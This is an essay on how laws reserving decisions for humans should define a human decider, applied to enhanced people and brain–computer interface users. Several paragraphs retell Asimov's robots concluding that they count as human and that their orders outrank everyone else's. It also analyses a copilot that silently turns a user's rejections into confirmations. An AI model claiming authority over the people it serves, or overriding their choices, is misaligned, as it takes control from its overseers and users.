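A Jotwell review of the role-reversibility article ties the idea to democracy. (Jotwell is a site where legal scholars recommend new work.) Under the rule of law, anyone who dispenses justice must also be subject to it. According to the review, some of the strongest enthusiasm for automatic judgments is found in authoritarian legal systems, which place officials above the people they judge.

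Being subject to the law is not enough for self-government, however. A tourist can be arrested but has no say in what the law is. If citizens are to govern themselves, the decider must either be one of them (the stricter condition) or answer to them (the looser one). A jury meets the stricter condition. A police officer usually meets the looser one, through a chain of superiors that ends with somebody voters can remove. Checking the looser condition means following that chain upwards and making sure that no link is a contractor whom nobody can dismiss. Several small Pacific states appoint foreign judges, so evidently the looser condition can be enough even for a court. Software could meet it as well as a foreign judge does, so a drafter who wants self-government to require humans has to argue for the stricter condition.

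Decisions can also be reserved for humans to keep power spread out and open to correction. Crootof and colleagues do not include this reason among their nine roles, though they offer the list only as illustrative. When an unlawful order needs ten thousand officers to carry it out, each of them has a chance to refuse, leak or delay it. Someone who can carry out the order by running one program ten thousand times faces no such obstacle. Two of the nine roles are similar. Humans can stop a system in an emergency, and they can slow it down, as they would if regulators curbed high-frequency trading by requiring human approval of each trade.

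What matters here is that the deciders are separate from one another. Human deciders have different upbringings and loyalties, nobody can alter them all overnight, and they eventually retire. A drafter can test an arrangement by counting how many deciders would have to cooperate in an abuse and asking who could alter or replace them all at once. Humans can fail this test too, for example when two officers depend on the same commander for their next promotion.

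### Species, and descent from a born human

The simplest eligibility test is membership of *Homo sapiens*. Its great merit is that people don't have to prove any ability to qualify, so it includes those with severe disabilities. It is also easy to apply and hard to fake. But it depends on the body, and the decision may come from somewhere else. In *Not Quite Like Us?*, the law professor Gervais (2023) asks what we would say of a human being whose brain had been replaced with a machine. The body would still have human DNA in every cell. Under a species test, it would be eligible to confirm biometric matches, even if a company ran the machine from its own offices.

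One could instead require that the decider was born human and has remained the same individual ever since. This test copes better with change, because someone whose genes, organs or brain have changed greatly since birth remains eligible. Her eligibility depends on her history, which includes a childhood among other people and colleagues who have known her for years. The test also limits the number of deciders, provided that copies don't all count as continuing the original, a problem that emulations raise.

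The weakness of the continuity test is that a person can pass it even after small changes add up to a very large one. For example, a company might supply an officer's implants and adjust them every month, each time making her slightly more inclined to approve. No single adjustment ends her existence, and she still remembers her childhood, but after ten years she approves whatever the company wants. The test counts her as eligible throughout, although by the end the rule serves almost none of its purpose.

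### Replacing a brain a little at a time

In a well-known philosophical thought experiment, surgeons replace neurons with tiny devices that do the same job. Suppose they replace 1 percent of an officer's original neurons every month, so that after eight years and four months she has none left. She keeps going to work the whole time, and nobody notices any difference.

A woman who has 1 percent of her brain replaced with artificial parts each month is surely human after the first month. If replacing 1 percent never turns a human into something else, she is also human at the end. Some people find that unacceptable because her brain is then entirely artificial. They have to say that she stopped being human in some particular month, or that for a stretch of months there is no fact about whether she is human. The ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand has the same form, and similar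 puzzles arise for most ordinary words.

A percentage limit on how much of an officer's brain may be artificial would be hard to defend. If the limit is 50 percent and 1 percent of her brain is replaced each month, she is eligible in month 50 and loses her post in month 51, although her work hasn't changed. A limit of 40 or 60 percent would be no easier to defend. The result would also depend on what is counted. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, on which reasoning heavily depends. If the rule counted neurons, an officer with an artificial cerebellum would have lost 80 percent of them and would fail, even though she still reasoned with the cortex she was born with, while an officer with an entirely artificial cortex would have lost 19 percent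 and would pass. Counting by weight would roughly reverse these results, because the cerebellum is small and its neurons are tiny.

The law could still draw a line. Gervais thinks that humanness may well be a matter of degree, but that a court would still have to put a given being on one side or the other. Voting ages already draw a line of this kind. People mature gradually, but a fixed age is better than an argument over every voter. An age limit works because everyone ages at the same rate and a birth certificate proves how old they are. A neuron limit has neither advantage. Nobody can count the neurons in a working brain, so officials would have to rely on estimates from the company that sold the devices.

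A better line would be based on an event that outsiders can observe and that bears on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to keep power dispersed, the important moment is when somebody else becomes able to alter the officer's judgment remotely. That could happen when surgeons have replaced 1 percent of her brain, or it could never happen.

Where to draw the line also depends on the harm a mistake would do. Gervais imagines a cyborg soldier who claims protection under the Geneva Conventions. An artificial arm raises no doubt that the soldier is human, but a device tied closely to the soldier's thinking might. A court could sensibly lean towards granting protection, because wrongly denying it to a human prisoner is much worse than wrongly extending it to something else. In the officer's case, either mistake would harm someone, since wrongly excluding her would deprive her of a career and wrongly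 including her would put the people she checks at risk.

### Mental capacities

One could ignore bodies and histories and ask only what the decider can do. This is appealing where the rule exists to catch errors, and it avoids the charge of prejudice against beings made from unfamiliar materials. Jowitt (2021), in *The Desirability of Legal Rights for Novel Beings*, gives the approach a philosophical basis taken from Alan Gewirth. Jowitt uses the term *noumenal agency* for what remains when everything particular about an agent is set aside, which is the ability to choose to act for some end it wants rather than merely react. He argues that we claim rights for ourselves on the basis of this ability, so consistency requires us to accept the same claim from any other being that has it. He concludes that it is at least morally desirable for the law to grant such beings personhood, so far as they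 need it for their rights to be recognised.

Jowitt's argument is about rights, which do not bring authority over others, so a capacity test for decision-makers has to require more than agency. Someone must then decide how much more to require and who does the measuring, and that power is easy to abuse. In the American South, officials kept Black citizens from voting by using literacy tests that the officials themselves judged.

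Isaac Asimov's short story "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) describes another way for a capacity test to go wrong. Asimov's robots must protect human beings and obey their orders, under laws that do not define "human being". A manufacturer wants to introduce robots on Earth, where they will meet many people who are neither trustworthy nor responsible, so it designs a robot, George Ten, to learn whose orders deserve to be followed. George Ten asks to discuss the problem with George Nine, the robot built just before him.

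The robots agree that an educated, principled and rational person has a better claim to obedience than an ignorant, immoral and irrational one, and that superficial features such as skin colour and disability are irrelevant. Most readers would accept both points. But the robots regard their own differences from people as merely physical too, and they consider themselves among the most rational and principled individuals on the planet. They conclude that they count as human in the sense that matters, and that their orders should take priority over everyone else's.

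This story is fiction and isn't evidence of how real systems will behave, but it is useful to a drafter because neither robot malfunctions. The manufacturer made two mistakes: it used capacity to rank people, which gives authority to whoever ranks highest, and it let the robots do the ranking. If capacity had been only a minimum standard, the Georges might have met it, but only as the equals of other people. They also could not have promoted themselves if someone else had applied the standard.

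Even then, the robots would meet a minimum standard. To exclude them, a drafter has to require something they would call superficial, such as having been born. Whether that requirement is superficial depends on the purpose of the rule. Having a body matters a lot for role-reversibility, because the police can arrest a body and a court can imprison it, but it matters little for spotting a false match.

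### Shared vulnerability and political recognition

The role-reversibility argument suggests that, to be eligible, a decider must be vulnerable to the decision and to the sanctions for getting it wrong. The main advantage of this test is that it gives the decider a reason to take care without requiring anyone to define "human". It also explains why we might distrust a very capable decider with nothing at stake.

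Read strictly, a test that requires judges to be vulnerable to the kind of decision they make disqualifies people whom nobody wants to disqualify. An immigration judge who is a citizen by birth will never face deportation, and no youth court judge can be tried as a child. A drafter can avoid this by requiring only vulnerability to the law in general, but that weakens the fellow feeling that made the test attractive. The test can also let in too much. An engineer might build a program that is designed to preserve its memory but loses some of it after every wrong verdict. The program would have something to lose, at least in form, but few people would accept it as a juror for that reason.

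The remaining possibility is to let the political community decide whom it recognises. The community already grants authority through elections, appointments and statutes, and the people bound by a decision arguably have the best claim to say what kind of being may make it. Recognition can also change as people learn more, even if the biology stays the same.

But communities can be wrong about whom to recognise. The courts that refused to treat women as "persons" for public office were applying the accepted view of their time. A legislature could make the opposite mistake and recognise a product after hard lobbying by its manufacturer. Putting membership of the community to a vote is also circular, because someone must first decide who can vote.

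### Combining the tests

Requiring a decider to pass all five tests would exclude the immigration judge and anyone whom the community had unjustly refused to recognise, because one test's wrongful exclusion would be enough to disqualify them. Accepting anyone who passes a single test would wrongly let in the Georges on capacity and the machine-brained body on DNA.

Using the tests for different purposes works better, as in Article 14(5), which requires competence in addition to being a natural person. A person can then be disqualified for lacking competence, but a program can't qualify by having it. A drafter who wants to keep power dispersed might add further conditions in the same way, such as that the two officers must not report to the same superior and that no outsider may be able to alter either one's judgment.

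The table suggests, for each purpose, which eligibility test to start from and what the rule should require in addition.

| Why the decision is reserved | Eligibility test to start from | What to require as well |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Mental capacities, as a minimum standard | Mistakes that differ from the machine's, and the power to overrule it |
| Accountability | Shared vulnerability, especially to sanctions | Enough time and information to have decided otherwise |
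| Dignity, weak version | Mental capacities, including understanding of people's circumstances | A real chance for the person affected to change the result |
| Dignity, strong version | Species or human origin | A reason why that status shows respect |
| Reciprocity | Shared vulnerability to the decision | Penalties that would matter to the decider |
| Self-government | Recognition by the political community | A way for citizens to remove the decider |
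| Dispersed power | Human origin and continuity | Independence from a common controller |

### One definition or several

These differences count against using a single definition for every law. A jury and a fraud check need different things from a decider, so a shared definition would probably be too strict for one or too loose for the other. But it would be intolerable for a woman with an implant to count as human at a polling station but not at a police station. Separate definitions would also give organisations a reason to look for the statute with the most convenient definition.

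Most of that trouble disappears if the law establishes for all purposes that anyone born human remains human, whatever doctors or engineers later do to them. "Born" would have to include children from artificial wombs. Particular rules could still exclude an altered person, but only on grounds that could disqualify anyone, such as a lack of training or a judgment under someone else's control. For beings who were never born, whether they qualify would depend on each rule's purpose. The law could then consistently treat a program as fit to check for fraud but unfit to sit on a jury.

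Many rules have several purposes, and these can conflict. If software became better than officers at rejecting false matches, error correction would be a reason to use the software, but reciprocity would still be a reason to keep the officers. A drafter should say in the rule which purpose comes first. Sometimes a rule can serve both. It could keep the two officers and let an independent program veto a match they have confirmed, so that the program could prevent a wrongful arrest but not cause one.

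## Applying the rule to cognitively enhanced people

An officer who takes a stimulant before her shift still belongs to the human species, is the same individual, and can go to prison. A person whose parents chose her embryo for its genes was still born human. Enhanced people therefore pass the tests based on species, continuity, mental capacities and vulnerability, and would fail the test based on recognition only if their community refused to recognise them. There is also little reason to say that the drug made the officer's decision. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) point out in *Autonomy and Enhancement* that many accounts of autonomy include the ability to reason, so a drug that improved someone's reasoning could make her decisions more her own.

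A rule that excluded enhanced people would be hard to write. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) defines enhancement as technology that improves someone's functioning beyond what is normal or gives her a capability that people normally lack. On that definition, even a COVID-19 vaccine is partly an enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* adds that no technology is an enhancement in itself, because the same ankle surgery can treat one cyclist's injury and give another a competitive edge. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) treats a police officer who has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and enhances a colleague who doesn't. To apply a ban, their police force would have to read both officers' medical records and exclude only the colleague, though both had taken the same drug.

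It is harder to say how enhanced people should share authority with everyone else. The answer depends partly on how much the two groups differ, and at the moment the difference is small.

### What drugs and embryo selection achieve

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one in each of four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken what. In each session, participants tried eight "knapsack" problems twice each, which are easier to solve with a systematic search. They had up to four minutes per attempt to choose, from 10 or 12 items with different weights and values, the most valuable set under a weight limit.

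On the drugs, participants found the best set about as often as on the placebo, roughly half the time, but the sets they chose were worth less on average. They also worked harder, and on methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Each time they moved an item in or out of the knapsack, they gained less value than on the placebo, apparently because they chose more randomly. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa.

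The participants took single doses at the high end of the clinical range and had never used such drugs before, so we can't learn much from the trial about regular users or about a tired officer at the end of a night shift. Packing a knapsack is also very different from comparing faces. But other evidence isn't much more encouraging. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found that the drug improved wellbeing but not cognition, though some of the tests may have been too easy to show a benefit. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis that found methylphenidate had some effect on memory but didn't significantly improve attention.

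These results should worry anyone who judges reviewers' work by how long they look at each match. A reviewer on a stimulant may look longer and seem more diligent without being more accurate.

Embryo selection means testing several embryos from fertility treatment and implanting the one with the best *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points over choosing an embryo at random. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if a score explains 5 percent of the variation in IQ between people, the score's standard deviation is 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points. Genetic variance among siblings is about half that among unrelated people, which reduces the standard deviation to 2.37 points.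 The best of five embryos will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 2.8 points, and the best of ten will be 1.54 above, a gain of 3.6.

So doubling the number of embryos adds less than one point, while a score that explained four times as much of the variation would double the gain. Even these figures overstate the gain, because scores for cognitive traits predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. The Guardian reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was advertising a larger gain, of more than six points, from choosing among ten embryos. By the calculation above, that would require a score that explained between 13 and 14 percent of the variation and lost no accuracy between siblings. No child selected in this way has grown up yet, so the independent estimate and the company's claim are both predictions.

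Raising a reviewer's IQ by a few points would make little difference to the two-person rule, because skill at recognising faces has little to do with general intelligence. A police force that wanted better reviewers would gain more from looking for "super-recognisers", the few people who are naturally exceptional at recognising faces.

### Wikler on raising the standard of competence

Much stronger enhancement could change who counts as competent. The philosopher Daniel Wikler argues this in a book chapter that *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes at length. He starts from people with mild intellectual disabilities, who may manage well on some farms but not in a city, which the more able majority has arranged to suit itself. Humane societies restrict these people's rights to protect them. Enhanced people might likewise rearrange the world to suit their own abilities, so that ordinary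 people could no longer safely handle their money or choose their medical treatment. Wikler concludes that the enhanced would then be entitled to restrict ordinary people's rights for the same humanitarian reason.

This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Roberts (2017) proposes in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* that the threshold for competence should depend on how risky a decision is. If enhanced people made everyday choices riskier, more unenhanced people would fall below the threshold, even though they were no less able than before.

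*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberty of incompetent people, but does not allow enhanced people to do the same to ordinary ones. This reply seems to need a fixed standard of competence, and Wikler's example of the farm and the city gives reason to doubt that one exists. It may be better to question whether the majority can arrange the world however it likes. Many countries, for example, require building owners to install ramps rather than leaving wheelchair users to stay at home. Wikler is probably right that nobody has a right to veto every change that disadvantages them, but a duty to keep ordinary life manageable for ordinary people is much weaker than a veto.

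Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, imagines a liberal state in which genetic enhancement is safe, affordable and open to all, but many people refuse it because they distrust the authorities. Their descendants become poorer and less healthy than the enhanced. Bognar sees no reason why these descendants could not keep the same political rights as the enhanced, and thinks that treating refusal as a sign of incompetence would be impermissibly paternalistic. He also takes seriously the worry that the enhanced would gradually entrench their power and dominate everyone else, and he doesn't claim that liberal theory can resolve it.

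Wikler writes about people's right to run their own lives. Authority over others is easier to lose, because nobody has a right to be the officer who confirms a match. Article 14(5) requires reviewers to have the "necessary" competence, and a force with a few brilliant enhanced reviewers might start treating their performance as the minimum. That would misread the article, because the necessary competence depends on how difficult the matches are. But if forgers learned to make convincing false faces, the minimum could legitimately rise and exclude most unenhanced officers.

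### Whether enhanced people would matter more

Wikler's argument doesn't depend on enhanced people having a higher moral status, and the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that they wouldn't have one. Agar (2012) sets out Buchanan's reasoning in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* before disagreeing with it. Buchanan treats being a person as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable has the full moral status of a person. Someone who does these things better is an enhanced person, but has the same status as everyone else. We already accept that differences in these abilities between people today don't affect their moral status.

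Agar replies that there may be further thresholds above the one we know. He compares them to the levels in a language school, which might divide its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Small differences within the intermediate class don't matter, but a student who improves enough moves up. All human persons may be in the equivalent of the intermediate class. Buchanan objects that nobody can describe what the next threshold would be. Agar answers that we should expect this, because anyone who really understood the mental ability that defined it would already have that ability. He concludes that such beings are possible and that we should avoid creating them, since their needs would take precedence over ours.

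Agar admits that we would also fail to describe a higher status if there were no such thing. He proposes that we defer to sincere beings with much better minds, as a mathematics student defers to a better mathematician. But the mathematician has no personal stake in the theorem, whereas these beings would be ruling on their own rank, much as Asimov's robots did. Their sincerity would be only a partial safeguard, because people can sincerely overrate themselves.

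Even if Buchanan is right about status, enhanced people might claim more power on other grounds. In *Egalitarianism and moral bioenhancement*, Sparrow (2014) thinks that people whom drugs or genetic changes had made more moral would have at least an initial claim to more say in political decisions, whether or not they had a higher moral status. He sees this as a reason to be suspicious of moral enhancement, and leaves open how far the argument applies to cognitive enhancement. Britain used to accept a similar claim for educated people, giving many university graduates a second vote until Parliament abolished the university seats in 1948.

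### Protecting the species boundary

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, would rather prevent such differences from arising. They argue that human rights depend on all of us belonging to one species, and that creating a new species or subspecies could easily lead to genocide or slavery. They also argue that only a body representing everyone on the planet, not any scientist or company, should decide whether to redesign humanity. Their draft treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, would ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with one that carries intentional, inheritable genetic changes.

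The treaty would not affect enhancements already in use. Stimulants don't alter inherited genes, and embryo selection involves choosing among unmodified embryos. Governments have also been unable to agree on a less ambitious treaty. In November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend talks on a treaty against human cloning, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). National laws have achieved more. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts more than 50 countries whose rules require restraint in editing the genes of future generations.

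One reply is that a person with a few edited genes would not belong to a new species, since she could still have children with other humans. Bognar rejects the idea that our genes define a distinct human nature that we lose when someone alters them.

The fear of slavery and genocide doesn't depend on that idea, because people have enslaved and murdered one another over much smaller differences than these. But belonging to the same species did not protect those victims. If the danger is that others will deny edited people their rights, or that edited people will deny rights to others, a law that guarantees equal rights to everyone born human addresses it more directly than the ban does. It would also protect children born after somebody had broken the ban. Such a law would not resolve the complaint that a few laboratories should not make this decision for everyone.

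### Enhancing people to oversee AI

Other people want enhancement because it might take humans beyond their present limits. If machines become too clever for ordinary people to oversee, one response is to make some people cleverer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, favours halting its development and using the time to make some people intelligent enough to *align* it (get it to pursue the goals its designers intend). Elon Musk argues that AI will make humans obsolete unless they merge with it through implants. Erler and Müller observe that the details of such a merger are far from clear.

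*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares implants with *brain organoids*, which are brain tissue grown from stem cells. Surgeons might one day connect this tissue to a person's brain. In Kitamura's model, mental ability is a single quantity, AI's share of it grows exponentially, and organoids can increase a person's share without limit. Implants keep people competitive for a while, but eventually people need organoids as well. The model contains no experimental data, and these results largely follow from its assumptions.

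If AI does grow exponentially, a single enhancement doesn't keep a person ahead for much longer. Suppose AI's ability doubles every year. Doubling a person's ability would then keep her ahead for one extra year, and multiplying it by ten would add about three years and four months. To stay ahead permanently, she would have to keep doubling her ability too.

Embryo selection is far too slow to keep up with AI development. An embryo chosen today would take more than twenty years to become a working researcher, and would probably gain only a few IQ points. Editing genes in adult brains would be quicker if it worked, but nobody has shown that it would raise intelligence. So the proposal depends on a long pause in AI development, or on AI progressing slowly.

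Even with more time, if only a few enhanced people can understand an AI system, everyone else has to trust them, and greater intelligence does not guarantee that they are trustworthy. This is a weaker objection to using enhanced people as researchers than to giving them the final decision. Following an explanation of a flaw is often easier than finding the flaw, so enhanced researchers could explain their findings to a mixed group, which would then decide.

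### A panel of two enhanced officers

Two enhanced officers can satisfy Article 14(5), but they might catch fewer errors than an ordinary pair, especially if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, methylphenidate made participants more alike in how much each move achieved, but it also made their choices more random. It is therefore hard to predict without testing whether two medicated officers would miss the same false matches.

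It is harder to hold people accountable for a decision if their employer pushed them to use the enhancement. Erler and Müller worry that soldiers could be pressured to use brain devices because they are expected to obey orders, and the same could happen with drugs in a police force. If an officer confirmed a wrong match while on a stimulant her superiors had told her to take, she would have a fair excuse.

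The suspect's dignity would suffer if the officers' reasons were too complicated for him or his lawyer to challenge, though no existing enhancement comes close to causing that. Reciprocity would remain as long as enhanced people ran the same risk of a false match as everyone else, but it would weaken if they became a separate, richer class, as in Bognar's thought experiment.

A single enhanced pair hardly matters for self-government and the spread of power, but thousands of pairs would. England largely restricted jury service to householders until the 1970s. Those jurors may have been competent, but they were also judging people who neither owned nor rented a home of their own.

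A legislature could reserve one of the two places for an unenhanced officer, but it would then have to define enhancement and inspect medical records. It would be simpler to forbid police forces from requiring or rewarding enhancement, set the pass mark by the difficulty of the matches, and draw each pair at random from everyone who passes. If a fifth of a large pool of qualified officers were enhanced, both officers would be enhanced in only about one pair in 25. If nine-tenths were enhanced, this would happen in about four pairs in five, and the legislature would have to decide whether a mixed panel was worth the definition and medical inspections that a reserved place requires.

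## Applying the rule to users of brain–computer interfaces

An officer with electrodes in her brain was born human and remains human, so Article 14(5) of the AI Act doesn't exclude her. It is harder to tell whether the word "confirmed" in the police record is her decision. Several pieces of software turn her intention into that word, and each can change the result. Some devices also act on her brain before she has decided anything.

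### What the devices can do

In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved Neuracle's Neural Electronic Opportunity (NEO) implant for clinical use. *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026) calls it the world's first invasive BCI system to be approved for this. That must refer to implants that read brain activity to control something, because doctors have treated Parkinson's disease with implanted stimulators since the 1990s. NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain, and in trials paralysed people used the implant to control a powered glove.

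Other implants reach into the brain tissue, but as of 2025 they were still confined to small pilot trials, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). They are becoming more dependable. UC Davis describes a robotic arm, developed at the University of California, San Francisco, whose software decodes a person's intended movements week after week without recalibration.

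All of these devices are for patients. Investors hope to sell to healthy people too, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Wired for the future* reports that OpenAI is co-funding Merge Labs, a BCI start-up with an expected valuation of $850 million. But *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (October 2026), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, finds that no commercial BCI has yet robustly taken anyone beyond normal human abilities in real-world conditions, despite marketing claims.

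The two organisations distinguish augmentation from treatment, rehabilitation and optimisation. Augmentation raises an ability beyond the range considered typical. In ordinary usage, treatment counters a disease, rehabilitation restores a lost ability, and optimisation improves performance within the normal range. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), one scenario the organisations discussed at a workshop concerned a neurosurgeon recovering from a stroke. Such a case would be awkward because software updates could move an implant from one category to another without another operation. An implant that steadied her hand would start as rehabilitation. If updates made her hand steadier than it had been before the stroke, that would be optimisation, and if it became steadier than any other surgeon's, that would be augmentation.

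RAND and its partner would therefore regulate BCIs by how people use them. They found that the difficulties depend mainly on where and how someone uses the technology, what others come to expect of the user, and who bears the risk, and much less on whether the use counts as augmentation. This approach suits rules that reserve decisions for humans, because even a decoder that merely restores an officer's speech can put the wrong verdict in the record. Such a decoder needs more safeguards when the officer is confirming a biometric match than when she is ordering a meal. The nine recommendations include protecting the right to refuse a device, which would help officers whose superiors press them to use one.

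### From intention to output

Suppose an officer has lost the ability to speak or move her hands. She compares two faces, decides that they belong to different people, and tries to say "reject". Electrodes pick up a small sample of the resulting activity in her neurons. A *decoder*, a program trained on recordings of her earlier attempts to speak, estimates which speech sounds she is trying to make. A second program works out which words she probably meant, and the result appears on a screen.

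Brain–computer interfaces can decode speech very well. In 2024, researchers at UC Davis reported that an implant got about 97 percent of a man's words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. The man had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. If the errors were independent, a 20-word statement would still have only a 54 percent chance of being entirely correct (0.97 to the power of 20). However, he could read the words on a screen and tell when one was wrong.

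The second program deserves more attention than the decoder because its errors tend to be biased towards whatever it predicts. Engineers call such a program a *copilot* when it helps to carry out what the user seems to intend. UCLA engineers tested two copilots on four people, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. Participants wore a cap that records electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) instead of having an implant. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second. In the other they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to marked positions.

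All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with it and could not do so without it. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) reports in its abstract that his rate of hitting cursor targets improved 3.9 times. In the single-block tests described in the paper's supplement, he succeeded in none of 32 attempts alone and in 10 of 32 with the copilot. The other three participants went from 10 to 25 successes out of 32, from 12 to 30 out of 32, and from 3 to 8 out of 16.

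The copilot picked up or put down a block automatically whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of a block or target that the camera had detected. The participant chose the rough destination, and the software chose the exact spot and moment. An earlier version also scored which block he seemed to be heading for, and on one occasion the arm picked up the wrong one.

Four people is a very small sample, and the researchers had stopped working with two other paralysed volunteers after a day because their brain signals were too weak for the method. The researchers also set the right answers to the tasks in advance. So the study is good evidence that a copilot can help someone reach a known goal, but it doesn't show how often a copilot would override someone with an unusual goal.

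Users don't always want more machine control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly automated systems can outperform direct user control, but that users have preferred to keep more control. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes the same trade-off across a range of designs, some of which only pass sensor information to the user, while others steer much of the time.

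Copilots help because many everyday actions follow predictable patterns, as Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* explains. Unfortunately, verdicts do too. Suppose the officer means to confirm 95 of 100 matches and reject five, and her decoder reads either intention correctly 80 percent of the time. Without a copilot, the system records 80 of her 100 answers correctly, including four of the five rejections.

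Adding a copilot that takes into account how often the officer confirms matches raises the system's accuracy from 80 to 95 percent, but leaves her unable to reject a match. In every 100 decisions, the decoder correctly reads "reject" four times and misreads a confirmation as "reject" 19 times. When the decoder reads "reject", the officer is therefore more likely to have meant "confirm", so the copilot records "confirm". It also records "confirm" when the decoder reads "confirm".

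A designer would probably notice a copilot that never recorded a rejection. One that failed to record a third of rejections could seem like an improvement if the police force looked only at overall accuracy. The force should measure accuracy separately for rejections and require the software to treat both answers as equally likely before it reads her signal.

### Choosing among replies that a machine wrote

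Software can also complete an answer that the user has barely begun. In 2024 Synchron, an American company whose implant sits in a blood vessel in the brain, showed a man with ALS choosing among replies drafted by one of OpenAI's models. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Bradford Smith, who also has ALS and moves a cursor with a Neuralink implant, had tried a chat program that listened to a conversation and offered him replies written by Grok, xAI's language model. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith chose Grok's joking suggestion of a bouquet of carrots.

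Information theory offers one way to measure how much of such a reply came from the user. Choosing one of *n* equally likely options conveys log₂ *n* bits, so picking one of four equally likely drafts conveys two bits. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next. A 300-letter reply therefore contains about 300 bits, and by this measure the user supplied less than 1 percent of it.

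A veto conveys even less information. If approval and refusal are equally likely, the choice conveys one bit, and if the officer approves 95 percent of the time, it conveys 0.29 bits on average. Yet a president who vetoes a thousand-page bill has plainly made a decision, even though other people wrote the bill, and so has a juror who says "not guilty" after a week of evidence. The number of bits measures how much the output depended on the user's final choice, but not the thinking that came before it.

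The measure can also overstate the user's part in the decision. If all four drafts confirm the match and differ only in wording, picking one still conveys two bits, but those bits affect only how the record is worded. The software has already determined that the match will be confirmed.

This also bears on Kitamura's model of enhancement, which includes what he calls consent authenticity. He assumes that any processing that directly determines whether a person's consent is valid must happen in her own brain. Her brain must also manage its exchange with the implant, so a more powerful implant can't extend her capacity for consent without limit. The assumption is plausible. But an ordinary brain can make a complete decision and send a very small signal, so the limit matters less for a veto than for a contract whose terms she must follow line by line.

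A menu of drafts should always include a refusal and a way for the user to write her own answer, since she may dislike every draft. Even then, an implant user is under more pressure to accept a draft than someone at a keyboard. If picking one takes two seconds and composing a reply takes two minutes, with a colleague waiting, she may pick one that is only roughly right.

### When the device acts on the brain first

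*Deep brain stimulation* uses electrodes to send small currents into a chosen part of the brain, usually to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014), the law professor Gregor Noll recalls sharing a hospital ward with Leif, a Swedish farmer who had just received a stimulator. Leif shuffled out behind a walker and came back about ten minutes later moving freely, after a nurse had switched on the current with a remote control. Over the following days, his speech became harder to follow. Another patient explained that Leif could turn the stimulator off before a conversation, but his tremor would then return.

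Leif knew what trade-off he was making and could reverse it. Effects on judgment may be harder for a patient to notice. In a 2007 experiment, Michael Frank and colleagues had people with Parkinson's disease choose between symbols after learning how likely each was to be rewarded. People normally slow down when two options are nearly as good as each other. Patients with their stimulators switched on did not, and tended to speed up. Choosing between symbols is very different from police work, but an officer comparing two very similar faces also needs to slow down.

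Asking what she would have decided with the device off won't always protect her decisions. In a case that Albert Leentjens and colleagues described in 2004, stimulation relieved a Dutch patient's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and drugs didn't control the mania. Without stimulation he was clear-headed but confined to bed. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, when they judged him competent, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. The unstimulated state was the right one to rely on for this decision, but a patient whose stimulator relieves a crippling depression might well reason better with it on.

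Being influenced by stimulation shouldn't by itself disqualify an officer, any more than taking a stimulant drug should. But someone with access to a stimulator might alter it between one match and the next, whereas nobody can change a dose of Ritalin once she has swallowed it. Since 2025, regulators in Europe and the United States have also approved stimulators for Parkinson's disease that adjust themselves in response to the patient's brain activity. The UN Secretary-General warned in October 2026 that governments might one day use neurotechnology to alter people's mental states (Moens, *UN warns against technology used to read citizens’ minds*).

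A sensible rule would require that the officer agreed to the setting when she was able to weigh its effects, and that nobody changed it during her shift without her knowledge. Her employer could also test her with the device on, using both easy and difficult faces, to see whether she still takes more care over the difficult ones.

### Weapons that could fire before the operator is aware

Noll mainly discusses a device that reads the brain too early, before the user is conscious of having seen a target. People can detect and classify a target in about 200 milliseconds, and a computer could pick up the brain's response at that moment and fire a weapon. Noll uses the word "neuroweapons" only for systems that use brain activity and bypass consciousness before the attack.

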